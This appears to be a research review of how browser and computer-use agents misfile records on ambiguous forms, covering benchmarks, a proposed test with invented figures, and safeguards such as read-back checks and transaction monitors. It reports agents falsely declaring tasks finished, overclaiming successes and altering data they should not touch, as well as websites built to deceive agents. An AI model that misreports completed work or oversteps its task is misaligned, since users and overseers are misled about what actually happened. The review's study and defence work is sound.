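In 75% of the failures the researchers classified for these six agents, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. In another 18%, it made every required change but also altered data it should have left alone. In the remaining 7%, it got stuck, usually by repeating the same action. These shares leave out about 250 failed runs that fitted none of the categories, most of which ended without a completion report. Including them lowers the 75% to 66%. The published instructions for the text-reading agents already included verifying that the task was complete before reporting.

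Three agents that saw only screenshots behaved differently. They passed between 10% and 34% of tasks on the ordinary websites, and in 57% of their classified failures on the altered ones, they got stuck. Researchers can learn little from testing false confirmations on an agent that rarely reaches the confirmation.

### False reports of success

Fabricated success, as Yin and colleagues call it, was the most damaging of the large groups of alterations. The website intercepts the agent's request, stores nothing and returns a response that looks successful, sometimes with a "Saved" message. After a set number of attempts, it lets requests through, so an agent that checks and tries again can still finish the task.

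The six agents encountered this alteration in 504 runs and failed 354 of them, or 70%. The failure rate ranged from 62% to 94%, depending on the model. When the researchers raised the number of intercepted requests from zero to three, the pass rate fell at every step for all three agents they tested.

False success also lowered the pass rate far more than decoys, such as near-identical products. The rate fell by 4.8 points with decoys alone, 51.5 points with a false success alone, and 57.1 points with both. The three groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is not clean, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

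In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell the worst-performing shares in an account and buy more of the best-performing ones. The first attempt to sell returned an error, and the agent sensibly found another way to place the order. The website then returned a forged response with the status "pending". The agent reported that it had sold the shares and placed both orders, although neither trade had gone through. It should have checked again when it saw the "pending" status.

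### How people did

People attempted 140 of the same tasks. Different people did the two versions of each task, so nobody could apply what they learned from one version to the other. Each person tried each task twice in a row, with a reset in between.

| | Ordinary website | Altered website | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First attempt** | 76.4% | 66.4% | 10.0 |
| **Second attempt** | 80.7% | 75.0% | 5.7 |

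The first attempt is the fairer comparison, because the agents had no chance to practise. On that measure, the average agent's drop was more than twice as large as people's. For people, the alterations mostly increased the effort required. On the first attempt, their median time rose by 8% and their median number of clicks, keystrokes and other browser events rose by 27%.

The size of the human drop is uncertain, though. Treating the two versions as separate samples of 140 gives a 95% interval from about zero to 20 points. Only four people did the main recordings, and their first-attempt pass rates on ordinary websites ranged from 60% to 89%. When someone else repeated 35 of the recordings, the results matched only 69% of the time. The evidence that people cope better than these agents is fairly good, but it is too imprecise to support an exact ratio.

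### How a forged response differs from an ambiguous form

BreakingWeb is strong evidence that agents trust confirmations too much, but its main alteration differs from the bookkeeper's form in ways that matter:

| | Forged response | Ambiguous form |
|---|---|---|
| **The message "Saved"** | false, because the server stored nothing | true, because the server stored a record |
| **A search for Northgate Tools** | finds nothing | finds a record |
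| **Saving again** | eventually works | creates a second wrong record |
| **What exposes the error** | almost any look at the saved data | a look at the customer's type |

An agent that learned to look up each record after saving it would do much better on BreakingWeb, but it could still file Northgate Tools as a person, see the name in the customer list and move on.

Only 39 of the 862 alterations in the table of layers act on the page itself. *PrimBench*, the documentation of an earlier version of the project, describes the ones most like an ambiguous form. One swaps the labels of two boxes, another makes a dropdown select the option next to the one the agent chose, and a third changes one field as the agent submits the form. The families that contain these three account for no more than five alterations in the published version. Even these are easier to catch than a wrong customer type,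 because the saved value differs from what the agent entered or does not match the label. On the bookkeeper's form, the record contains every value exactly as the agent typed it, and the error is in a value the agent never entered.

The failure labels also need care. Yin and colleagues used a program to divide the runs with a missing change into two groups, depending on whether the agent's last note contained a word such as "saved", "submitted" or "done". By this rule, "I have submitted the form" counts as trusting a misleading success, while "I have finished this task" counts as merely stopping too early. They acknowledge that the division is fragile and rely on the two groups combined. The combined 75% doesn't depend on the keywords, but calling these runs "belief failures" suggests that the agent thought it had succeeded, when the program established only that it chose to stop.

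The models are from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer agents make far fewer mistakes on ordinary office tasks. But Artificial Analysis found that newer agents still report most of their flawed work as done, so the weakness BreakingWeb exposes has probably shrunk rather than disappeared.

### Changing what a click does

In *StressWeb* (April 2026), Bai, Wang and colleagues came closer to an ambiguous form by changing the meaning of an action without changing the page's appearance. They generated ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email program, and wrote 149 tasks. Eight models, most of them from 2025, attempted each task in seven settings, for 1,043 runs per model.

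One setting was the ordinary website. Two made the page harder to read, and two made actions unreliable through random failures or pop-ups. In the remaining two, some buttons that normally respond to a single click needed a double click, and a single click only selected them. This rule was written on the page in one of these two settings, and the agent had to work it out in the other.

The score is the share of checkpoints passed, averaged over the eight models:

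| Setting | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary website** | about 54% |
| **Cluttered page code** | 49.8% |
| **Actions that fail at random** | 46.1% |
| **Distorted layout** | 45.8% |
| **Pop-ups** | 43.0% |
| **Double click needed, rule stated** | 31.3% |
| **Double click needed, rule not stated** | 26.2% |

Changing what an action does hurt agents much more than hiding things or interrupting them. Stating the rule on the page recovered only about 5 of the 28 lost points. The gain was about 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but almost nothing for GLM-4.6V. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix an ambiguous form with a line of explanatory text. However, the published agent instructions abbreviate the list of available actions, so readers can't judge how easily an agent could double-click once it knew it had to.

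Agents tended to repeat an action instead of trying something else. In the two double-click settings, about 96% of runs contained the same action twice in a row, compared with 58% on the ordinary websites, and one agent repeated an action 92 times.

The agents also claimed more successes than they had. In the worst case, an agent claimed 5.3 successes for every real one, so at least 81% of its claims were false (1 − 1/5.3). The human testers, all graduate students in computer science, passed every checkpoint in every setting. Bai and colleagues label these testers an "oracle" and use their results as an upper bound, so the results are a poor guide to how an ordinary user would do.

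Unlike the customer form, which moves on as expected, the page doesn't move on after a single click that only selects a button, so an attentive agent can see that something is wrong. Bai and colleagues' checkpoints also read the page instead of a database, so they could miss a record that looks right but has the wrong type.

### Preselected options and unhelpful labels

Other paired tests have changed the controls. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) studied dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards something they didn't want. They built 600 tasks in two versions, one with a dark pattern and one without, and ran each agent ten times on each. Without the pattern, agents completed 99–100% of the tasks, so the tasks were easy. With it, they reached the unwanted outcome in 60–79% of runs, compared with 31% for people.

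One category covers additions that the user has to notice and remove, such as preselected premium shipping. This category is the most like a form with a default type. The agents fell for these additions in 50–86% of runs, depending on the agent, and people fell for them 54.5% of the time. People did much better than the agents elsewhere in the test, but most of that advantage disappeared here. *SusBench* (2025) found that people did no better than the best agent across its dark patterns. Its 29 participants avoided 67.5% of them, and the best of five agents avoided 68.3%.

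These patterns are deliberately deceptive, whereas a customer form usually misleads by accident. But the results are a reason not to assume that a person would have filled in the form correctly. Whether people do better than agents seems to depend on the form control.

Two studies tested the opposite change, making a page easier for agents. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, built pairs of interfaces with the same functions. The success rate of one small model, Qwen3-VL, rose from 13% to 59% on the versions with clearer states, steadier layouts, explicit step controls and built-in instructions. The human participants compared screenshots and didn't attempt the tasks, so the study has no human success rate to compare with the agents'.

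In *Affora*, Gao (2026) found that such gains depend on what was wrong with the page. In one administrative program, some items were behind labels that didn't predict their contents. Agents found these items in 16 of 71 attempts before a redesign and 46 of 72 after. The redesign made no real difference for items that were already visible (82 of 88 before and 81 of 90 after). Gao also deliberately damaged a working online shop and then repaired it. Successes fell from 33 of 216 attempts to 16 after the damage, then returned to 34 after the repair. This recovery is good evidence that the damaged feature caused the fall, rather than drift in the agents or the set-up.

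### A proposed test for ambiguous forms

None of these experiments varies how a form sets a record's type and then checks which type the application saved. The following test is a proposal, and its results are invented.

The researcher builds two versions of the bookkeeper's customer form. The explicit version has a required pair of buttons, "Company" and "Individual", with neither selected. The implied version omits them and files any customer with a personal name as an individual. It has a different required pair of buttons, such as for the customer's preferred language, so that both forms take the same number of actions. The instruction includes the answer to this extra question.

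Everything after that is the same in both versions. They display "Saved" and show the type on the record's page, where the agent can discover a mistake. That page also has an "Add contact" button, so an agent can leave the name boxes empty and still record Maria Keller.

The researcher should confirm that the explicit buttons appear in the agent's view of the page, because otherwise the agent isn't being tested on an explicit version. In an online shop that Gao tested, agents got full marks in 9 of 117 attempts when the page's code hid its radio buttons, and in 80 of 117 once the redesign included them.

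The choice of tasks matters as much as the form. Many agents will simply fill in every box for which they have a value. This is what such an agent would save under the two rules described earlier:

| Task | If a personal name makes a person | If a company name makes a company |
|---|---|---|
| **Add a company with a named contact** | wrong | right |
| **Add a private customer who has an employer** | right | wrong |

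A test with only the first kind of task would give this agent 0% on one form and 100% on the other, although it understood neither. With equal numbers of both kinds, it would get 50% on each form. Two people who know the work should also agree on the type each instruction calls for before any agent sees it.

After every run, a program checks that one new record has the right type and name, and that the agent left no stray customer records. It also logs whether the agent reported completion. The researcher resets the data and repeats each task several times on each version of the page, in random order.

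Suppose there are 25 tasks of each kind and four runs per task in each version, or 400 runs in all:

| | Right, explicit version | Right, implied version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company with a contact** | 92 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 75 |
| **Private customer with an employer** | 92 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 1 |
| **All tasks** | 184 of 200 | 108 of 200 | 38 |

The overall difference of 38 points is a poor summary because it depends on the mix of tasks. The implied form causes many more failures on the company tasks but no more on the other kind. If the agent reported completion every time, its false-completion rate on the company tasks would be 8% with the explicit form and 83% with the implied one.

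To find the uncertainty in the 75 points, the researcher compares the two versions task by task. With four runs each, the explicit version can be ahead by up to four:

| Extra right runs with the explicit version | Number of company tasks |
|---|---|
| **4** | 12 |
| **3** | 6 |
| **2** | 4 |
| **1** | 1 |
| **0** | 2 |

Dividing each number of extra runs by four gives a difference between 0 and 1 for each task. The calculation is then:

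```
mean difference                  0.75
standard deviation across tasks  0.315
standard error                   0.315 / √25 = 0.063
95% interval                     0.75 ± 2.06 × 0.063 = 0.62 to 0.88
```

The factor 2.06 is the usual one for a sample of 25, so the implied form lowers this agent's score by 62 to 88 points on tasks like these.

Four runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so treating the 200 runs on company tasks as independent would give an interval that is too narrow (66 to 84 points). For the same reason, adding tasks usually improves the estimate more than adding runs. Four times as many tasks would halve the standard error, while more runs of the same 25 would not reduce the error due to differences between tasks.

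A third version of the page could keep the rule but state it beside the last-name box: "Customers with a personal name are saved as individuals." If the agent then did well, it had failed before because it didn't know the rule. If it still failed, it either missed the sentence or didn't act on it, as many agents apparently did in the double-click test.

The last part is a human baseline, using people who do this kind of work but haven't used the program. Each person should see only one version of any task. Suppose their success on the company tasks falls from 94% to 64%, a drop of 30 points with a standard error of 8. The agent's drop of 75 points, with a standard error of 6.3, is 45 points larger. The standard error of that gap is √(6.3² + 8²), or about 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 25 to 65. This would mean the form misleads people but misleads the agent considerably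 more. If people's success also fell by about 75 points, the form would be the main problem, and a better agent might not be enough to solve it.

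## Preventing the error through agent checks and clearer forms

An agent can guard against a wrong customer type before it opens the form, when it decides what the user wants, just before it clicks Save, and just after. This table shows which errors each check would catch if the agent carried it out well:

| Error | Learn the record types first | Ask the user | Compare before saving | Read the record back |
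|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The request fits a company or a person** | no | yes | no | no |
| **A visible dropdown is on the wrong type** | no | no | yes | yes |
| **A hidden rule sets the type** | if existing records or help pages reveal the rule | no | only if the agent knows the rule | if the application displays the type |
| **The application stored nothing** | no | no | no | yes |

### Learning the record types first

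The bookkeeper probably has other company customers on file. Before adding Northgate Tools, the agent could open one of them and see which boxes are filled in, where the contact's name appears, and whether the page shows a type. If every company has empty name boxes and a separate list of contacts, the agent has a good example to follow. A help page may also state the rule, as Salesforce's does for leads.

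This takes a few steps, and only once per application if the agent keeps notes between tasks. It won't help with a setting that changes from one form to the next, such as Jira's default to the last type used. In an empty application, the agent would have to create a trial customer and delete it, which is risky if the application emails new customers.

Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in Salesforce AI Research's *SCUBA*. They tested nine agents on tasks drawn from interviews with Salesforce users. In one setting the agent received only the task, and in the other it also received a demonstration of how a person had done the same task or a similar one. The *SCUBA* slides include a demonstration for creating a queue, which specifies which menu to open, what to enter as the label and email address, which object and members to add, and when to save.

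| Agent | Task only (300 tasks) | With a demonstration | Highest possible score on 260 tasks without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, browser** | 51.3% | 53.9% | 59.2% |
| **o3, browser** | 45.7% | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4, browser** | 34.7% | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser** | 31.0% | 46.2% | 35.8% |
| **Agent-S2.5 with GPT-5, screenshots** | 39.0% | 40.4% | 45.0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4, screenshots** | 27.0% | 47.7% | 31.2% |
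| **OpenAI CUA, screenshots** | 16.0% | 28.9% | 18.5% |
| **UI-TARS-1.5-7B, screenshots** | 2.7% | 9.2% | 3.1% |
| **OpenCUA-7B, screenshots** | 0.7% | 5.4% | 0.8% |

The last column is included because the two settings probably didn't cover the same tasks. Eight of the nine scores with demonstrations correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 260, and most can't come from 300. If the agents failed the missing 40 tasks, they would have scored higher on the remaining 260 even without demonstrations. Six of the nine gains are too large to be explained this way, but those for GPT-5, o3 and Agent-S2.5 could be, so demonstrations may not have helped those three agents.

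Dai and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better planning, but the agents that worked from screenshots still often clicked in the wrong place. The paper's abstract reports savings of 13% in time and 16% in cost, but in its results table no agent's cost fell by more than 12%, and three agents became more expensive. These figures also leave out the work of recording the demonstrations.

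Dai and colleagues don't report wrong record types separately, but a demonstration seems well suited to the customer form. If someone showed the agent how to leave the name boxes empty and add the contact afterwards, it would create the right record without being told the rule. But the agent might copy those steps for a private customer who has an employer, and file that person as a company.

### Asking the user

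If the bookkeeper had written "Add Maria Keller from Northgate Tools", the agent could ask, "Should the customer be Northgate Tools, with Maria Keller as the contact?" The bookkeeper can answer this because it is about the books. Asking which boxes to fill in would be much less useful, because the bookkeeper may not know the form's rule either.

Suppose the agent interrupts the bookkeeper with a question that takes one minute to answer, and correcting a misfiled customer record takes 30 minutes. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that the agent has chosen the wrong type is above 1 in 30, or about 3%. But the agent has to estimate that chance, and agents tend to be overconfident about their own work.

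Some agents already stop to ask, though usually about other matters. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran six agents on 16 websites, each with a different manipulative design. On one website, a checkbox for sharing the user's information was already ticked. Four general-purpose models running in browser-use left it ticked, although two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, mentioned it in their reasoning. In one of these two runs, the reasoning was that the box needed no action because it was already ticked.

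The other two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, stopped and asked the user. Tang and colleagues explain that the agents' developers had built in rules for sensitive actions, such as payments and subscriptions. Choosing a customer type is unlikely to trigger such a rule.

The researchers also studied whether a person watching the agent would help. Each of 22 participants did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching a recording that they could pause or skip. These are some of the rates at which participants avoided the manipulation:

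| Design | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful option already selected** | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| **Confusingly worded question** | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| **Important information disguised** | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| **Registration that only looks compulsory** | 40.0% | 25.0% |

In Tang and colleagues' table of results, supervision helped in ten of the 16 tasks, made no difference in four where everyone already avoided the manipulation, and hurt in two, although they write that it helped in 14. Each percentage in the table comes from only about 11 people.

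Operator also accounts for part of the improvement, because it stopped on its own to ask about the preselected option. Many participants avoided a manipulation without recognising it, by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising the agent and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen.

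Supervision would probably help less with the customer form. A person watching the agent would see it enter the right names in boxes with matching labels and get a "Saved" message, so nothing unexpected would prompt them to interrupt. The three people who approved the Citibank payment were in much the same position.

### Comparing the change before saving

Before it clicks Save, the agent can list what the user wants and compare it with what the form displays:

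```
             wanted             on the form
type         company            not displayed
company      Northgate Tools    Northgate Tools
contact      Maria Keller       first name Maria, last name Keller
```

The comparison is useful only if the agent treats "not displayed" as unresolved, because an agent that skips the first line will find that everything matches.

Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, built a more elaborate version called Veer, which works alongside an agent in the browser. Veer first determines what the user has permitted from their instruction, and nothing on the website can expand that permission. It tracks relevant settings, including ones from earlier pages, and predicts the consequence of each action before it is taken. If the action would do something the user didn't ask for, Veer plans how to change the setting responsible, carries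 out the plan while checking that each step worked, then returns control to the agent.

For example, if a shop automatically adds a warranty to the cart, Veer removes it and lets the agent check out. A simpler safeguard could block the checkout, which would also prevent the purchase the user wanted.

Yang and colleagues tested Veer on two collections of deceptive websites, TrickyArena and WebDecept. A safe completion is a run that finishes the task without the unwanted outcome.

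| Test | Unwanted outcome, no defence | Unwanted outcome, Veer | Safe completion, no defence | Safe completion, Veer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TrickyArena, one deceptive design** | 29.5% | 4.5% | 60.2% | 85.2% |
| **TrickyArena, several designs** | 54.4% | 14.7% | 38.2% | 67.6% |
| **WebDecept** | 37.5% | 0.3% | 28.6% | 41.0% |

A low rate of unwanted outcomes can be misleading, because an agent can avoid them by doing nothing. VIGIL, one of the other defences in the comparison, cut unwanted outcomes on WebDecept to 9.5%, but the agent completed only 10.2% of the tasks. With Veer, the agent completed 41.0%, compared with 47.6% without a defence, partly because two of the seven WebDecept scenarios don't define a safe way to finish. In the other five, Veer raised task completion from 50.2% to 57.3%.

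Veer requires an extra assessment before every action, and more work whenever it intervenes. It also has no access to the website's code or database, so it has to infer everything from what the browser displays. It could detect a dropdown set to "Individual", but if the server sets the type after the click, its prediction would be a guess.

### Deliberate deception and accidental ambiguity

The results on deceptive websites are not error rates for ordinary forms, because researchers designed those websites to push users in a particular direction. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), which introduced WebDecept, describes pop-ups and banners whose text a language model writes to suit the user's goal, as well as links that lead somewhere unexpected.

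The developer of the customer form gains nothing when the form records Northgate Tools as a person. The form has no urgent message, extra charge or request for personal data, so an agent trained to look for manipulation would find nothing suspicious. Someone who knew the form's rule might consider it sensible, since most customers with a personal name are people.

Still, the two problems overlap when a form has a preselected option. The agent faces the same control whether the designer chose the default to make money or to save typing. The results of Tang and colleagues are therefore relevant to a visible type dropdown, but have little bearing on a type that depends on which boxes are filled. Veer's approach may carry over better than a search for manipulation, because it checks whether the result fits the user's request and doesn't depend on the designer's motive. Nobody has yet tested it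 on an accidental error of this kind.

### Checking the stored result before it becomes permanent

Some effects appear only once the server acts, so checking carefully before the click cannot reveal them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrated this in *Beyond Approved Actions* with 38 pairs of operations. The two operations in each pair looked identical to a reviewer beforehand, but one had a hidden extra effect. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed what was visible, it allowed 8 and held back 30.

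Each verdict applied to both operations in a pair, so the model allowed 8 harmful operations and held back 30 harmless ones. A reviewer with the same information who allows x of the harmless operations can stop at most 38 − x of the harmful ones. The customer form has the same problem, because the completed form looks the same whichever rule the server follows.

The researchers' system, EffectMatch, avoids the problem by letting the server act and checking the result before it becomes permanent. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect only when a program commits it and which the program can cancel until then. EffectMatch works in this order:

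1. The application lists the changes it approves, before the agent acts.
2. The agent's operation runs inside a transaction that stays open.
3. EffectMatch collects every change in the part of the database it monitors, including changes the database made automatically.
4. It commits the transaction if the two lists match, and otherwise cancels it and blocks any later step that depends on it.

In the researchers' example, the application has approved marking an invoice as paid, but the database also creates a notification:

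```
approved    invoice 4711: status changes from pending to paid

actual      invoice 4711: status changes from pending to paid
            notifications: one new entry
```

EffectMatch would cancel both changes. An agent that saved first and then reopened the invoice would see "paid" and miss the notification. If EffectMatch can't confirm that it has detected every relevant change, it marks the result as indeterminate and doesn't commit it.

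Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced errors, such as a missing change, a duplicate or an altered value, and counted how many incorrect results each method made permanent:

| Test | Incorrect results | Made permanent by the simpler method | Made permanent by EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 tasks in a PostgreSQL database** | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| **12 shopping, support and travel tasks** | 117 | 117 | 0 |
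| **206 tasks of the same kinds** | 492 | 276 | 0 |

In the PostgreSQL test, the simpler method checked whether the submitted command was allowed. In the other tests, it cancelled the changes if a tool returned an error. EffectMatch kept all 618 correct results in the largest test, while the simpler method discarded 21 of them because an error had occurred during those runs, even though the runs recovered from it.

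EffectMatch also rejected all 80 incorrect results in the MySQL database and all 24 in ToolSandbox, a set of simulated everyday apps. On GitHub, where it couldn't hold changes back, it read the data after each request. It detected all 40 altered titles and blocked the next step, but the titles stayed altered.

A perfect detection rate is less surprising than it sounds, because a program can easily compare two complete lists. Writing the list of approved changes is harder. The researchers wrote independent lists for the 3 database tasks and 12 of the business tasks, but for the 206 tasks they used the saved result of a correct run. We can learn little about detection from the experiment with real agents, because all 108 runs produced the right result. EffectMatch initially failed to save three of those results, until the researchers fixed how it handled the end of a run.

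The check added far less time than an agent's model takes to choose its next click. Across 18 business tasks, the median run took 4.35 times as long with the check, but the difference was only 1.08 milliseconds. For a PostgreSQL operation, ensuring that no change could escape the monitoring raised the median time from about 13 to 29 milliseconds.

EffectMatch would catch the bookkeeper's wrong record only if it compared the customer type. If it compared only the kind of operation, the table and the number of changes, a new person and a new company would both count as "one new customer" and the wrong record would pass. The approved list must also come from someone other than the agent. If the agent wrote it by copying the values it was about to submit, the list would contain the same mistake and the wrong record would match it.

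The method needs control of the database or the route to it, so the company that runs the application would have to install it. An agent using someone else's website can't keep a transaction open.

### Reading back the type

Such an agent can use read-back, which means opening the record after saving it and comparing the stored values with the intended ones. Yin and colleagues recommend this as the remedy for false "Saved" messages. In their online shop, for example, an agent that has added an item should open the cart and check whether the item is there.

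The researchers didn't test the remedy, but their results suggest that a general instruction to verify the task before finishing isn't enough, because the agents already had one. Allowing more actions doesn't seem to solve the problem either. The researchers repeated 36 failed runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 had reached the limit of 40 actions, this time allowing 60, and 28 of them failed again.

An agent told to "verify" must choose what counts as evidence, and the easiest evidence is the name it expects. That name appears on the customer form whether the record is right or wrong, as it did in the balance report that misled the BigCapital agent.

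A better instruction names the field and tells the agent what to do if the field is missing:

```
1. Before saving, write down the intended customer type.
2. After saving, open the new customer's own page.
3. Copy the value of the field "Customer type".
4. Compare it with the type you wrote down.
5. If there is no such field, filter the customer list by type.
6. If that isn't possible, report that the type is unchecked.
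```

The agent should write down the requested type before it looks at the stored value, because seeing the value first can influence how it remembers the request. It should then copy the stored value, because it could write "the customer looks right" without ever finding the field.

In the earlier example of 100 runs, a search for "Northgate Tools" passes the 63 right records and the 27 wrong ones, so 30% of the records that pass are wrong. If the agent instead checks the type and misreads it 5% of the time, about 61 records pass, and one or two of them (about 2%) are wrong. The agent would also question about three correct records.

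Some of those false alarms could come from wording. *AJ-Bench* (2026) warns its judge models that the accessibility tree may contain an application's internal names, which can differ from the names users see. A company customer might appear there as "organisation" or "B2B". The agent should work out what the value means in that application before changing anything.

Read-back adds perhaps two to four steps per record, which is modest in a run of several hundred. The agent should do it immediately after saving. In the BigCapital run, a check at that point would have caught the wrong customer before the agent attached two invoices and a payment to it. Even an immediate read-back can't undo a welcome email that has already been sent, and in an application like Salesforce, correcting the record can delete data. If the agent can't just edit the type, it should ask before deleting or converting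 the record.

### A form that states the type

The form's developer can make most of this unnecessary by asking for the type openly and repeating it after the save:

```
Customer type (required)     ( ) Company    ( ) Individual

After saving:
"Saved company customer Northgate Tools. Contact: Maria Keller."
```

When neither option starts selected, nobody can leave the wrong one in place by accident. The high failure rates with preselected options are indirect evidence for this design, but no experiment has yet measured how it affects the number of records created with the wrong type. The user has to click once more for each customer, which might annoy a business that deals only with companies. If the developer lets users save a personal default, the original problem returns for any agent working in those users' accounts.

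Requiring a choice also doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose correctly. It might choose "Individual" because the request mentions Maria Keller. The more detailed confirmation gives it a second chance to notice the mistake, since "Saved individual customer Maria Keller" plainly conflicts with the request.

A confirmation that names the type is only a recommendation for now, as no study has measured its effect. Some agents may also not act on it. On one of Tang and colleagues' shopping websites, which secretly added an item to the cart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate and checked out anyway. Seventy percent of the people working alone avoided the extra item.

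Broader redesigns do have measured benefits. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) compared an ordinary website with one restructured for agents, using three models and five tasks. The success rate rose on all five tasks, and the increase was statistically significant on three, which required agents to extract, compare and select information. Similar changes might help with forms that agents have trouble reading, but an agent can find the right information and still not know what a form will save.

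### Accessibility labels

A control can have two labels, the one on the screen and the accessible name, which screen readers announce and many agents read. They normally match, but a developer can set them separately:

```
<label for="ln">Last name</label>
<input id="ln" aria-label="Company name">
```

A sighted person sees "Last name" beside this box, but the accessibility tree lists the box as "Company name" because `aria-label` takes precedence over the visible label. An agent that relied on the tree would type "Northgate Tools" into the box, and the application would save it as a person's surname. The agent would have followed its instructions and read its input correctly.

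Mismatches like this are common on websites that AI models build. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) examined 90 websites built by coding agents, 30 for each of three projects. In one project, 16 of the 30 had a visible label that didn't match the accessible name. One button displayed the site's name and slogan but had the accessible name "Go to course catalog". Text boxes and dropdowns lacked reliable names or labels on 27 of the 30 websites in one project. The problem may also affect what agents learn. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) examines missing labels in the collections of app screens that developers use to build agents.

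Good accessibility information helps agents operate software. When *Tactile* (2026) gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the agent's success rate on tasks in Mac programs rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was 10.0 percentage points in programs that supported accessibility well and 5.6 points in those with limited support. But Codex started from a lower score in the second group, so the relative gains were almost the same, at 22% and 20%.

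These results come from comparing more information with less, so they don't measure the effect of wrong information. Gao's online shop is closer to a test of wrong information, because the page's code hid its radio buttons from agents, but a hidden control differs from one with a false name. Yin and colleagues included only one alteration that misaligned a label with its box, which is far too few to estimate an effect.

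A controlled test of misleading names still seems to be missing. It could keep the visible form the same and change only the accessible name of the last-name box:

| Accessible name | Agent that reads only the tree | Agent that sees only the screen |
|---|---|---|
| **"Last name"** | normal performance | normal performance |
| **None** | has to guess from nearby text | no change |
| **"Company name"** | likely to enter the company | no change |

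These are predictions. The most useful result would come from an agent that has both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, since it would have to decide which label to trust. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends combining the two because the tree is incomplete on many websites. If the tree gives a field a false name, an agent that checked it against the screenshot could notice the conflict, but an agent that preferred the tree would gain nothing from the screenshot.

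The same paper also describes websites that place tooltips and help text at the very end of the page's code, with no link to the control they explain. A note such as "Customers with a personal name are saved as individuals" could appear beside the last-name box on the screen but come after everything else in the tree, where an agent might not connect it with the box. A developer can link the two with the attribute `aria-describedby`.

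### Tools that bypass the form

An application can also offer agents a tool that creates the record directly:

```
create_customer(
    type:     "company" or "individual"    required
    name:     text                         required
    contact:  text                         optional
)
```

The agent no longer has to operate a dropdown or guess which box affects the type. If it omits the type or enters an invalid one, the tool returns an error.

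The benefit depends on those details. If the type were optional, the tool would need a default, and the agent could overlook that default as easily as a preselected dropdown. An overlooked dropdown is how a software incident in Yu and colleagues' simulated company ended up under "inquiry-help". A tool that accepted any text could store a value the application can't process, as happened with the automatic email reply in OfficePrism. The developer also has to maintain the tool alongside the form and keep their checks the same. Jira's AI assistant, for example, didn't match the form's checks on required fields.

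Structured tools are a sensible recommendation, but these studies don't directly compare the same agents creating the same customers through an ambiguous form and through a tool. A fair comparison would need to check the database in both cases, because the server could still apply its old rule and record any customer with a personal contact as an individual. For the same reason, the tool should return the customer type that the application stored, not just repeat the agent's request.
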